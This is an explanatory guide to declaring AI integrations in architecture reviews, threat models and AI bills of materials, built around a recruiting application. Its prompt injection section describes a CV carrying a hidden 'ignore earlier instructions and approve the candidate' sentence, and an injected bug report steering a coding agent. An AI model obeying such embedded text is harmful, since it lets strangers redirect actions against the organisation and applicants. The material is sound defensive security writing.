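# Declaring AI integrations in architecture reviews and application threat models

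## Architecture reviews, threat models and the rule that AI must be declared

Organisations that build or buy software usually examine a design before committing much money to it. One common way is an architecture review, a meeting or written process in which people from several departments examine a design and approve or refuse it before a team builds or changes the system. Another is a threat model, a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether the work was good enough. For both, many organisations now require a team to say when its application contains an AI integration, which is any point at which the application calls, embeds or depends on an AI model, whether a provider hosts the model or the organisation runs it. The team's statement, with the facts a reviewer needs to assess the integration, is a declaration.

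### What an architecture review decides

Larger organisations often give the job to a standing architecture review board. *Build and operate an effective architecture review board*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends members from security, development, enterprise architecture, infrastructure and operations. The main review comes after the design phase and before the decision to build or buy, because a project that goes ahead without sign-off risks rework later, when changes do more damage to budget and schedule. An optional second review, shortly before deployment, checks that the finished system matches the approved design.

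The review produces a decision and a record of it. AWS advises boards to record every approval, every reason for sending a design back and every exception to policy, and to give each exception an expiry date. Under the University of Rochester's *IT Architecture Review Committee Policy*, in force since April 2024, the committee must approve any new system before the university commits to a purchase, and any change to an existing system that materially affects core functions, integrations or data flows. Depending on the case, submitters bring system diagrams, security assessments or impact analyses, present the design and answer questions. The members then vote, attach any conditions, and enter the result in a decision log.

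Under George Mason University's *Architectural Standards Review Board (ASRB) Review Process*, requests that appear to carry low risk and complexity go straight to purchasing or implementation, the board rules on medium-risk requests, and the most complex may need a special approval process. A review takes six to eight working weeks on average. The board weighs factors including the sensitivity of the data and the connections to university systems.

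Neither university lists AI among its criteria. Reviewers at either could still learn of a model from a diagram or a vendor's documents, if someone had included it. At George Mason, the omission could also keep a request from the board's closer scrutiny, because the product may look simple.

### Threat modelling in four questions

An architecture board considers cost, fit and maintenance as well as security. Threat modelling is narrower. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. A team therefore studies a description of the system, usually a drawing, and tends to find the problems that are visible in that description.

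Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends the exact wording of each. "What are we working on?" should produce a simple picture that the whole team accepts. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it invites people to reconsider all the parts that already exist, where changes cost most.

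Asking "What can go wrong?" gives the team a list of threats. The plain wording lets people without security training contribute and avoids a debate about what counts as a threat. Each entry needs some detail to be useful later. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends that it name the attacker, any preconditions for the attack, what the attacker does, and the consequences for users and for whatever the system is meant to protect.

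The team then asks of each threat, "What are we going to do about it?" It can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents that nobody uses again. Securing the pictures is a heavy burden, so the sensible answer is to stop collecting them. Each decision becomes a work item, and Microsoft considers a threat model incomplete until those items exist.

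The question "Did we do a good job?" started as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats and filed tickets. Shostack has since widened it to include whether the work was effective and worth repeating. The manifesto's version uses "good enough" instead of "good", which he thinks helps beginners but draws attention away from the longer term.

Microsoft suggests reserving at least two hours for a session and expects most of the first hour to be spent reaching a common understanding of the architecture and the scenarios. That understanding answers the first question, and the answers to the other three depend on it.

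### The diagram and the six threat categories

The usual picture is a data flow diagram. Take a recruiting application in which applicants upload CVs and recruiters read them. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five elements, all of which appear in it: the trust boundary, explained below, and these four:

- An external entity is a person or system outside the team's direct control, such as the applicant.
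- A process is a task that receives, modifies or redirects data, such as the web service that accepts the upload.
- A data store holds data permanently or temporarily, such as the database of CVs.
- A data flow is the movement of data between the others, such as the CV on its way from the applicant to the web service.

Diagrams of this sort date from the 1970s. The Shostack + Friends Blog describes the trust boundary as the critical later addition. A trust boundary is a dashed or dotted line that shows where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. In the recruiting application, one separates the public internet from the organisation's web service. Calls that cross it often need authentication, and the application may have to validate or block the data.

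To find threats, a team can check each element of the diagram against six categories, whose initials spell STRIDE. The definitions below follow Microsoft's documentation for its Threat Modeling Tool, and the examples apply them to the recruiting application.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | A stranger logs in with a recruiter's stolen password |
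| Tampering | Changing data without authority | An applicant alters a rival's exam grade in the database |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A recruiter deletes an application, denies it, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | An applicant opens another person's CV by changing a number in the page address |
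| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | A flood of fake uploads takes the site down on closing day |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An applicant's account acquires an administrator's powers |

Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices, who might otherwise overlook whole categories of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. A more basic limit is that a team can apply the six categories only to what is on the diagram. Microsoft warns in its training material that leaving out parts of a system risks deploying it with vulnerabilities.

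### The parts of an LLM application

Suppose the recruiting firm now adds a large language model (LLM), which takes text, and often images, as input and produces text. The model is one of several components. The developers write a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for every conversation, such as to score each CV against the job requirements. The recruiter's question, "Who are the five strongest candidates?", is the user input. Before the model answers, the application fetches relevant documents, here the CVs and the job description, from a store and adds them to the model's input. This step is called retrieval.

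Some applications also have memory, which Google describes in its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) risk map as the means of retaining context and facts across interactions. Many have tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a calendar booking or a database query. The model requests a tool, and the application runs it. An LLM that chooses and carries out several such steps, with little or no human approval between them, is an agent. The output comes last and may be an answer on the recruiter's screen, a score for the database or another tool request.

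Each time the model runs, the application combines the system prompt, the memory, the retrieved CVs, the recruiter's question and any earlier tool results into one prompt. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls this step "a first-class security boundary" because trust assumptions accumulate there without anyone stating them. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from those before it.

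### One input for instructions and data

Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which tokens are instructions and which are material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains this by comparing it with databases. Applications query databases in a language called SQL. Attackers used to type SQL commands into web forms and have the database run them. Parameterised queries solved the problem by having the developer send the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command.

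A prompt has no such separation. In David C's example, an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developers meant the CV to be data, but the model may still act on the sentence. This is called prompt injection, where text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's.

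Developers try to mark the difference with delimiters around the CV, labels for each speaker's role, or a warning that what follows is untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the weakness to the model's architecture. All tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each token affects the processing of others, so a token from a CV can influence the result as much as one from the developers. LLMON is an attempt to train models to distinguish instructions from data by wrapping every instruction and piece of data in a typed block with its own identifier.

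How much could better training achieve? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, derived a limit. Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one such vector and must guess whether it came from the trusted instructions or from untrusted content, when both are equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

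½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9 the best possible guess is still wrong 5% of the time, and the error disappears only at exactly 1. When tokens first enter the model the distributions certainly overlap, because a word like "you" has the same vector in an instruction as in a CV.

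The result is firm only at the model's input. Deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text, it depends on an overlap that Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove. The result also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed in practice, and good training may well reduce that rate. It does not apply to designs that enforce the separation by other means, such as a program outside the model that decides which tool requests to allow.

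David C concludes that designers should treat an LLM as "inherently confusable" and limit the harm a confused one can do. If the application runs tools based on the model's output, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. So for the recruiting firm, it matters a great deal whether the model can only rank CVs or can also send email.

### The rule and the reason for it

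In *AI Security Governance* (2026), a guide for security and development teams, Mend.io advises organisations to make it policy that every AI integration "be declared in architecture reviews and included in application threat models" (under "Disclosure obligations"). It also recommends building this disclosure into the templates for architecture reviews and threat models to keep an inventory current. The guide's premise is that AI is often already in production by the time the security team hears of it.

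Mend.io sells application security software, so it benefits commercially if organisations believe they have more AI than they know of. The guide makes that claim without figures. Mend.io's commercial interest is less of a reason to doubt the disclosure rule than to doubt the advice about scanning, because a team can follow the rule by adding a question to a form.

Microsoft, which sells both AI and security products, makes a similar demand in its engineering guidance. *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document, during design, how data moves through the system's AI components, where the trust boundaries lie and what each tool is allowed to do. It does not separately require teams to declare AI integrations, but a team that gives this documentation to its reviewers declares the integration by describing it.

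The argument for the rule is that reviewers will naturally assume a component is ordinary code if nobody mentions a model. Google's *SAIF risk map components* describes ordinary code as following predictable instructions, with the user's input triggering fixed code that determines the outcome. In the recruiting diagram, an arrow leads from the CV database to a process labelled "CV scoring". A reviewer who takes that process for ordinary code will ask who can see the scores and whether an upload could contain a malicious file, but will see little reason to ask about the wording of a CV. An applicant's wording might fool a keyword counter into giving too high a score, but it can't make the counter send an email.

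If the process is an LLM with access to email, a sentence written by a stranger and stored in the database might steer the application. The arrow from the database can carry that text to the model, even though it looks harmless because both ends lie inside the organisation's own trust boundary. Microsoft advises treating every boundary where external data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. Reviewers can't follow that advice if the process isn't labelled as containing a model.

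The later steps also fail to correct the mistake. If the team answers "What are we working on?" incorrectly, it lists no injection threat and plans no defense against one. A mechanical check at the end then finds the diagram, threat list and tickets in order, and the board logs its approval of a system that differs from the one in use.

Specialists disagree about how much threat modelling has to change. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) argues that existing methods were made for deterministic software and need adapting or replacing. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) holds that the four questions and ordinary data flow diagrams work for LLMs without extension, and adds only a list of LLM-specific threats to help with the second question. The declaration rule does not depend on who is right, because even Shostack's list is meant to be applied to each LLM component in the system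 model, and someone must first have added that component to the model.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of AI. A model that estimates fraud risk from transaction amounts doesn't take written instructions, so an attacker can't tell it to send an email. Reviewers still have reason to want it declared, because its behaviour depends on training data as well as on code they can inspect. Google accordingly adds data, training and model development to the usual list of things to secure. But these risks are different, and reviewers need different facts to assess them.

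## Which integrations must be declared, and when they must be declared again

The disclosure rule in *AI Security Governance* applies to AI integrations but doesn't define the term. The guide's advice on inventories, which gives an idea of the range, lists AI services that applications call over the internet, models downloaded from public registries, models an organisation trains itself, AI features inside bought software, agents, and coding assistants.

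An organisation also has to decide how simple a model can be and still count as AI. HITRUST, which certifies the security of IT systems, sets the threshold very low. Its examples include an LLM, a linear regression function (a formula that fits a straight line to data) and a set of rules written by experts. If an organisation copies this definition, its teams avoid arguing about whether their software is really AI, but they also have to declare scoring formulas that have run for years. That is tolerable only if declaring a simple formula takes a few minutes.

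Staff can also use AI that isn't part of any application. In one of HITRUST's examples, staff at an online job board upload CVs by hand to a chatbot's website, along with standard prompts. The job board's software doesn't call a model, so HITRUST classes this as an AI-enabled process, not an AI-enabled system. A team presenting the job board to an architecture review would have nothing to declare. But the CVs still reach an outside company's model, and a sentence hidden in one can still distort the model's output, so the organisation also needs a policy on staff use of chatbots.

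### Hosted, downloaded and in-house models

A call to a hosted model is easy to recognise in code, because the application sends text to a provider's address and receives a reply, but it can be harder to tell which model answers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each model ID refers to one snapshot, whose weights (the numbers a model learned in training) never change. Some older models also have shorter aliases that point to the most recent snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. A reviewer who doesn't know the naming scheme couldn't tell from a declaration which of these names could later point to a different snapshot.

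An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The organisation needs no provider account and receives no invoice, so people outside the team may never learn that the model exists. Its version stays fixed until the team replaces the file, but its origin is hard to establish. A team can check the file using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Kovrr's *AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI governance software, explains that if the hash of the file in use matches that of the download, the team is running the file it received. The match does not verify the training data or rule out tampering before publication. Kovrr advises teams to record what they checked and what they took on trust.

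A team that trains its own model can know the training data and the version, but it has more to protect than the running application. OWASP's *General controls*, part of a guide from a software security non-profit, notes that engineers normally avoid sensitive data during development, whereas training a model typically requires it. If the recruiting firm trained its own ranking model on ten years of hiring decisions, its data scientists would be working with the applicants' personal details. The weights need protection too, because a thief can use them to prepare attacks on the model.

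### Bought software and agents

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) describes hospitals that depend on AI inside electronic health records and remote monitoring devices. The vendors' security, data handling and model integrity are difficult to verify. A team that buys such a product may not know which model it contains.

*AI Security Governance* makes procurement and legal staff responsible for flagging AI in new agreements for online software. But a vendor can also add an AI feature to a product the customer has used for years, with no new agreement to read and no code for the customer to write. A review policy like the University of Rochester's could cover such a feature, but somebody has to notice it first. A contract clause requiring vendors to announce AI features before turning them on would partly solve this problem.

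An agent is difficult to declare because the tools it depends on can change while it runs. OWASP counts the skills and services that agents use dynamically as suppliers of an AI system, including those used through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools). An agent may choose a tool from a registry after reading the tool's description, so nobody can write a complete list beforehand. Kovrr recommends that the team instead list the registries and capabilities the agent may use, and have the application refuse everything else. Reviewers can then assess the worst that the permitted tools could do, even if they can't predict which ones the agent will pick.

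### Coding tools

A coding assistant such as Copilot reads a project's source code and suggests or makes changes. It runs on the developer's machine or in the systems that build and test the software. The released application doesn't include the assistant, so customers use ordinary code that a model wrote. If the recruiting firm had used an assistant to write a keyword counter, an applicant's CV would reach the counter but never the assistant, so nothing in the CV could instruct the assistant.

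The coding tool therefore gives the team no reason to draw an LLM in the application's data flow diagram or to list prompt injection among its threats. Adding the tool to every application's threat model would repeat the same entry many times and might distract reviewers from applications where strangers' text does reach a model. The application does inherit any mistakes in the generated code. *AI Security Governance* recommends putting that code through the same security review as human-written code, including scans for vulnerabilities and leftover passwords or keys.

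The tool still needs its own threat model, covering the development environment. An assistant may read confidential code and credentials and send them to a provider. If it can run commands, an instruction hidden in a bug report or a downloaded library might make it alter the software before release. Teams that use the same tool with the same permissions can share one threat model.

The application's own review must still cover AI in two situations. If the assistant writes code that calls a model, that call is an AI integration regardless of who or what wrote it. If the team gives a coding agent credentials for the live system so that it can repair faults there, the agent can change the running application and therefore belongs on the application's diagram.

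### Changes that should reopen a declaration

A declaration describes an application as it was when declared. *AI Security Governance* recommends scoring the risk again whenever an AI system's access scope, data inputs or decision authority changes.

HITRUST requires an organisation to carry out threat modelling when it identifies a new AI security threat, before it deploys a new model, when a security incident involving the AI system occurs, and in any case at least twice a year. Under a companion requirement, the organisation must also keep a register that describes each threat and names the component concerned.

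The table compares these rules with five changes that can each make an approved AI integration more dangerous.

| Change | Example in the recruiting application | Named in *AI Security Governance* as a reason to re-score | Named by HITRUST as a reason for threat modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or version | A newer LLM ranks the CVs | No | Yes for a new model; the text does not mention versions |
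| New tool or permission | The model can now send email | Yes, if "access scope" includes what the AI can reach | No |
| New data source | The application starts reading applicants' websites | Yes | No |
| Edited system prompt | Someone deletes an instruction to ask before sending | No | No |
| Less human approval | Rejections go out without a recruiter's consent | Yes | No |

HITRUST partly makes up for the gaps through change control. It requires organisations to document, test and approve every model change before deployment, including version upgrades, and to read the provider's release notes. The same specification applies similar controls to agents and plugins. These checks may well catch a fault in a new email tool, but they don't require anyone to consider how an attacker could now use the tool through a hostile CV, as a threat model should.

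A developer can remove some human approvals by changing a setting. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one, introduced on 30 October 2026, that has a model approve or deny some of an agent's requests for tools and permissions. Switching it on changes who makes those decisions, even though the agent, its tools and its data stay the same.

Neither list includes prompt edits. HITRUST also leaves system prompts off its list of things to keep under version control, although it mentions them in a separate documentation requirement. Other bodies go further. RAND, a US research organisation, lists a control under which teams document and review all configuration changes, which would reasonably include changes to prompts. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has a principle on documenting data, models and prompts, but it defines threat modelling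 as part of design and development, which gives little guidance on edits after release. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, advises organisations to treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures, but someone making a one-line prompt edit may not consider it major.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), from the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, offers one way to grade changes by how much scrutiny they need. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an "adaptive" change if it doesn't expose federal data to new services, and the provider tells its customers within ten business days after finishing. A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, for instance by training on it, is "transformative". The provider must give notice at least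 30 business days before starting and again at least ten days before.

These rules govern what providers tell customers, and an organisation could use the same grading in its own reviews. But for an LLM with tools, it seems safer to follow HITRUST and examine a new model before deployment. The new model may respond differently to an injected instruction, and a review ten days later could be too late to prevent damage.

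### Changes that no code release reveals

Many organisations run their security checks only when they release code changes. A developer changes a file, an automated pipeline builds the application, scanners examine the result, and a reviewer approves it.

Kovrr points out that editing a system prompt changes what a model does without replacing any component or starting a build. This becomes a problem when the prompt is stored outside the code, for instance in a database that managers can edit through an administration page. Suppose the recruiting firm's prompt tells the model to ask a recruiter before sending any email, and a manager deletes that line to save time. The application uses the new prompt on the next request, although no scanner or reviewer has seen the edit. The architecture board's records still describe an application that asks a recruiter first. Kovrr adds that people outside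 engineering often make such edits without review, though it gives no figures.

One remedy is to keep the prompt in the code, so that each edit goes through a release. OpenAI recommended this to its customers when it set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored reusable prompts on its servers. The release process must also send prompt edits to a person for review, since a scanner for vulnerable components won't flag a deleted sentence. A stronger remedy is to enforce the restriction outside the model. If the application's own code holds every email until a recruiter clicks "send", deleting the restriction from the prompt does little harm.

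Reviews miss provider updates because they happen on the provider's computers. The model name chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. An application that uses this name sends the same request before and after each update, so its owners have no release to review. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

Specifying a fixed version helps, but the model's behaviour can still change. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers whose applications use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix was an improvement, but a model that reads scanned CVs better may also read instructions hidden in them better. Anthropic keeps a model's weights fixed but warns that changes to the surrounding request router, safety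 classifiers and sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

Both companies document these things publicly, but nothing in the customer's code or release process draws attention to the updates. Someone has to follow the provider's announcements, and running a fixed set of tests on a schedule can reveal some unannounced changes.

Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. A team that builds on a preview could therefore have only two weeks to test a replacement, declare it and get it approved.

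HITRUST's twice-yearly threat modelling limits how long any of these changes can go unreviewed, but a prompt edit made the day after one session could still go unreviewed for nearly six months. For a team using chat-latest, the model could change several times in that period.

### Risk tiers and a flaw in the arithmetic

An organisation that reopens declarations this often can't give each one a full review. *AI Security Governance* proposes scoring every AI system from 1 to 3 on five dimensions and adding up the scores.

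| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal business data | Personal, financial or regulated data, or intellectual property |
| Decision authority | Gives advice; people decide | Influences significant decisions, with human review | Decides with little human oversight |
| System access | Read-only or none | Can write to non-critical systems | Can write to critical systems, infrastructure or customer-facing services |
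| External exposure | Internal and isolated | Internal, with possible indirect effects outside | Customer-facing or reachable from outside |
| Supply chain origin | Reputable vendor with a published security programme | Maintained open source of known origin | Unknown, unsupported or unvetted |

A system with a total of 5–7 is in the low tier and gets a standard security review and light monitoring. At 8–11, it gets an enhanced review, mandatory access controls and quarterly audits of its behaviour. The guide requires a design review only at 12–15, where it also requires a full security assessment, continuous monitoring and an incident response plan.

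Consider an autonomous agent that can write to critical systems. It handles no sensitive data, works in an isolated internal environment and comes from a reputable vendor. Its total is

3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9

which puts it in the middle tier, where the guide requires no design review. Giving the agent customers' personal data raises the total only to 11, so it stays there. Yet the guide's own example of a deployment that needs different treatment from a coding assistant is an agent with write access to a production database.

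The fault is in adding the scores, which lets a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another. A reputable vendor makes a tampered model less likely, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can delete. A system that scores 3 on decision authority and 1 on everything else totals 7, which puts it in the lowest tier. The guide also warns that a single integration change can move a model from the lowest tier to the highest. Under the guide's scoring, that requires at least five more points. One dimension can add at most two, so the change would have to affect at least three dimensions at once.

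A simple fix is to put any system that scores 3 on decision authority or system access in the top tier, whatever its total. The agent then gets its design review, but the number of reviews rises. Of the 243 possible combinations of scores, 51 (21%) reach the top tier on their total alone. Five of the nine possible pairs of authority and access scores contain a 3, and each pair can occur with 27 combinations of the other three scores, so the new rule covers 135 combinations. Another six total 12 or more without a 3 on either dimension, which brings the top tier to 141 combinations, or 58%.

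Real systems aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so the workload may not grow in the same proportion. An organisation whose models mostly summarise documents for staff would have few extra reviews. Another organisation might have a tool that rewrites public help pages, with an editor approving every change. The tool scores 3 for access because it can write to a customer-facing service, but its total score might be only 8, and a full assessment would probably be excessive.

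Requiring a 3 on both dimensions would add only ten combinations to the top tier and would still include the agent. It would miss a system that makes decisions without human review but can write only to non-critical systems, such as one that rejects applicants no recruiter has seen. To cover both systems with less work, an organisation could keep the broader rule but have it trigger only the design review, and use the total score to decide whether a system also needs continuous monitoring and the other top-tier measures.

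## The written record of an AI component

A declaration can be a short entry on a review form or an AI bill of materials, which is a longer record that software can process. The form is better for showing reviewers what an AI integration is allowed to do, and the bill of materials is better for helping an organisation find every application that uses a particular model.

### The entry on the review form

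The entry below describes the recruiting firm's LLM, supposing that Anthropic hosts it and that the model can draft emails but not send them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | claude-sonnet-4-6, a fixed snapshot |
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for a job and drafts replies to them |
| Business owner | Head of recruitment |
| Technical owner | Lead developer of the recruiting application |
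| Data in, and its sensitivity | CVs (personal data, written by applicants); job descriptions (public, written by staff); recruiters' questions (internal) |
| Data out, and where it goes | Scores, to the CV database; draft emails, to the recruiter's screen |
| Hosting | Anthropic's servers, which the application calls over the internet |
| Connected applications | CV database, email service |
| Access | Reads CVs for the open job; writes scores; cannot send email, because the application waits for a recruiter to click "send" |

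The form has two owners because they know different things. The head of recruitment can explain why the firm wants the rankings and is likely to notice if recruiters stop checking them. The lead developer knows which model ID the code sends and should receive the provider's notice that the model will shut down.

Data sensitivity usually refers to the harm a leak would cause. With an LLM, it also matters who wrote the data. A page from an applicant's public website isn't confidential, but the applicant could have hidden an instruction in it. The example therefore lists who writes each input as well as the input's classification.

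The access field is easy to fill in too vaguely. "Connected to email" could mean that the model drafts messages for a recruiter or that it can send them to any address. Reviewers need to know which actions the model can take, on what data, and who has to approve those actions.

A form like this works well for one application. But if a researcher reports that someone has tampered with a popular open-weight model, staff at an organisation with 300 applications would have to read 300 forms, in which teams may have written the model's name in several different ways. For ordinary software, organisations handle this problem with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software's components. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), also called an SBOM for AI, extends the list to models, datasets and the other parts of an AI system.

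### The G7's fifty elements

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency led the work, and agencies from the other five G7 countries published it with them. The document lists fifty elements in seven clusters, which a team should provide in addition to those of an ordinary SBOM.

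| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date and signature, and the tool that produced it |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, including its components, data flow and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, version, hash, training, limitations and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
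| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operational figures such as uptime |

For an architecture review, the most useful element is probably the system data flow, which describes how data moves between components. The working group's examples include the source and destination of each flow, the external services the system calls, and the protocols agents use to communicate. In the recruiting firm's record, this element would show that applicants' CVs go from the database to Anthropic's servers. The team may link to its data flow diagram instead of writing a description.

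The system data usage entry covers what happens to the data after it arrives. It can link to documentation on whether anyone uses the data to improve the model, what the provider logs, and whether the system derives metadata from users' input. For example, a provider might train its next model on applicants' CVs, which an arrow in a diagram wouldn't show.

The model version identifies the release, so reviewers can tell whether the model in use is the one they approved. The model hash gives stronger evidence, because a substituted file with the same version number would have a different hash. A separate element names the hash algorithm so that others can recompute the hash.

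The security controls element lists general measures, such as encryption and access control, and AI-specific ones, such as input filters and protection against prompt injection. It is much less precise than a hash. One team might write "prompt injection controls" because its system prompt warns the model about untrusted text, while another might write the same thing because a person approves every action outside the model. Their entries would be identical, although the second team has much better protection.

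Friedman and Leiserson make a similar criticism in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs. They call the security controls element open-ended at best, and doubt that the G7 list can serve as a baseline when the document describes the elements as "not mandatory". They are concerned with records that companies exchange and process automatically. An open-ended answer causes less trouble in an architecture review, where someone can ask the team what it meant.

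The list is also unclear about retrieval. Its examples of datasets are for training, fine-tuning and evaluation, while it gives databases as an example of system components. A team could therefore record the CV database as a component and never fill in the sensitivity element, which is listed under datasets. Yet this database holds the applicants' personal details, and strangers can put text into it. Friedman and Leiserson avoid the problem by explicitly including datasets used for retrieval.

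### Hosted models and unknown values

A team that downloads a model can compute its hash and inspect the file, while a customer of a hosted model can examine only the provider's documentation and the model's replies.

| Information | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The release or file that the team downloaded | The model ID, if it refers to a fixed snapshot |
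| Hash | The team computes it | Unknown |
| Parameter count | The team can work it out from the file | Unknown unless the provider publishes it |
| Training data | Often documented only in part | Unknown unless the provider publishes it |
| Input and output types | In the model's documentation | In the provider's documentation |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors who can't access the model file to record the hash as unknown. They should also record the version as unknown if the producer doesn't supply one. An application that calls chat-latest has no fixed version to record, so the team should enter the alias and mark the version behind it as unknown.

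If a provider publishes nothing about a model's architecture or training, the customer may have to write "unknown" for 14 of the 23 model and dataset elements: all ten dataset elements, both hash elements, the model's properties and its training properties. This is still more useful than leaving them blank, because a blank could mean the team forgot to look. Reviewers who see "unknown" can tell that they need assurance from elsewhere, such as a contract or their own tests.

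The rule for ordinary SBOMs is more exact. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on 29 July 2026, replacing the US government's 2021 version. Under the new guidance, authors should state whether a missing value is unknown or withheld, which the older rule on "known unknowns" had left ambiguous. Authors who redact security-related information should also give recipients a way to ask about it, and recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential component data.

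For a hosted model, the label for a missing value depends on who writes the record. The recruiting firm doesn't know the hash of Anthropic's model, so it writes "unknown". If Anthropic supplied a record without the hash, it would have to write "withheld", since it has the file. A customer that copies a provider's record into its own should keep the provider's label, because the customer could try to negotiate for a withheld value.

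Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and state explicitly what is missing, hoping that customers will then press for more disclosure. That seems reasonable, though a reviewer who sees the same unknowns on every form may stop reading them.

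CISA treats AI as software and applies the same minimum elements to it. Nine of the 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, and the other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies. None of the eight identifies a component as an AI model. An SBOM could therefore meet the guidance and include an LLM that a reviewer overlooks, unless the reviewer recognises its name. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need additional data, such as the contents of model cards (documents on a model's uses, training and limitations), but adds no AI fields and refers readers to the G7 document.

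CISA also expects a new SBOM with every version or update, but the customer of a hosted model can't produce one for changes the provider doesn't announce. CISA recognises that frequent SBOMs for online software in general could overwhelm both the producer and the customer, and leaves the right frequency for later work.

### Writing the record in CycloneDX or SPDX

CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used SBOM formats. CycloneDX is a project of OWASP, and its current version, 1.7, is also an Ecma International standard (2025). The example below is a complete CycloneDX 1.7 record for a different case, in which the recruiting firm downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further on past hiring decisions. The names and the hash are fictional.

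```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "cv-ranker",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Recruiting Ltd" },
      "name": "cv-ranker",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "9f2c4e1ab07d3358c6e9f4a2d1b8705e3c7a6f90e4d2b15837ac0e6f9b1d42c8"
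        }
      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "example-base-model",
            "version": "1.0"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-generation",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "hiring-decisions" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "hiring-decisions",
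      "type": "data",
      "name": "Past hiring decisions",
      "data": [{ "type": "dataset", "classification": "confidential" }]
    }
  ]
}
```

Unlike the eight general fields, the type "machine-learning-model" lets a search find every model in the organisation's records, whatever its name. The pedigree section lists the base model the firm started from, so if somebody later discovers a flaw in it, the firm can find everything it derived from that model. The dataset is a separate component, and the model's entry refers to it by its identifier, "hiring-decisions".

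Teams should run their records through a validator, since they can follow an official example and still get the format wrong. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* gives the manufacturer as plain text in some examples, but the version 1.7 reference requires an object containing a name, like the one in the fragment.

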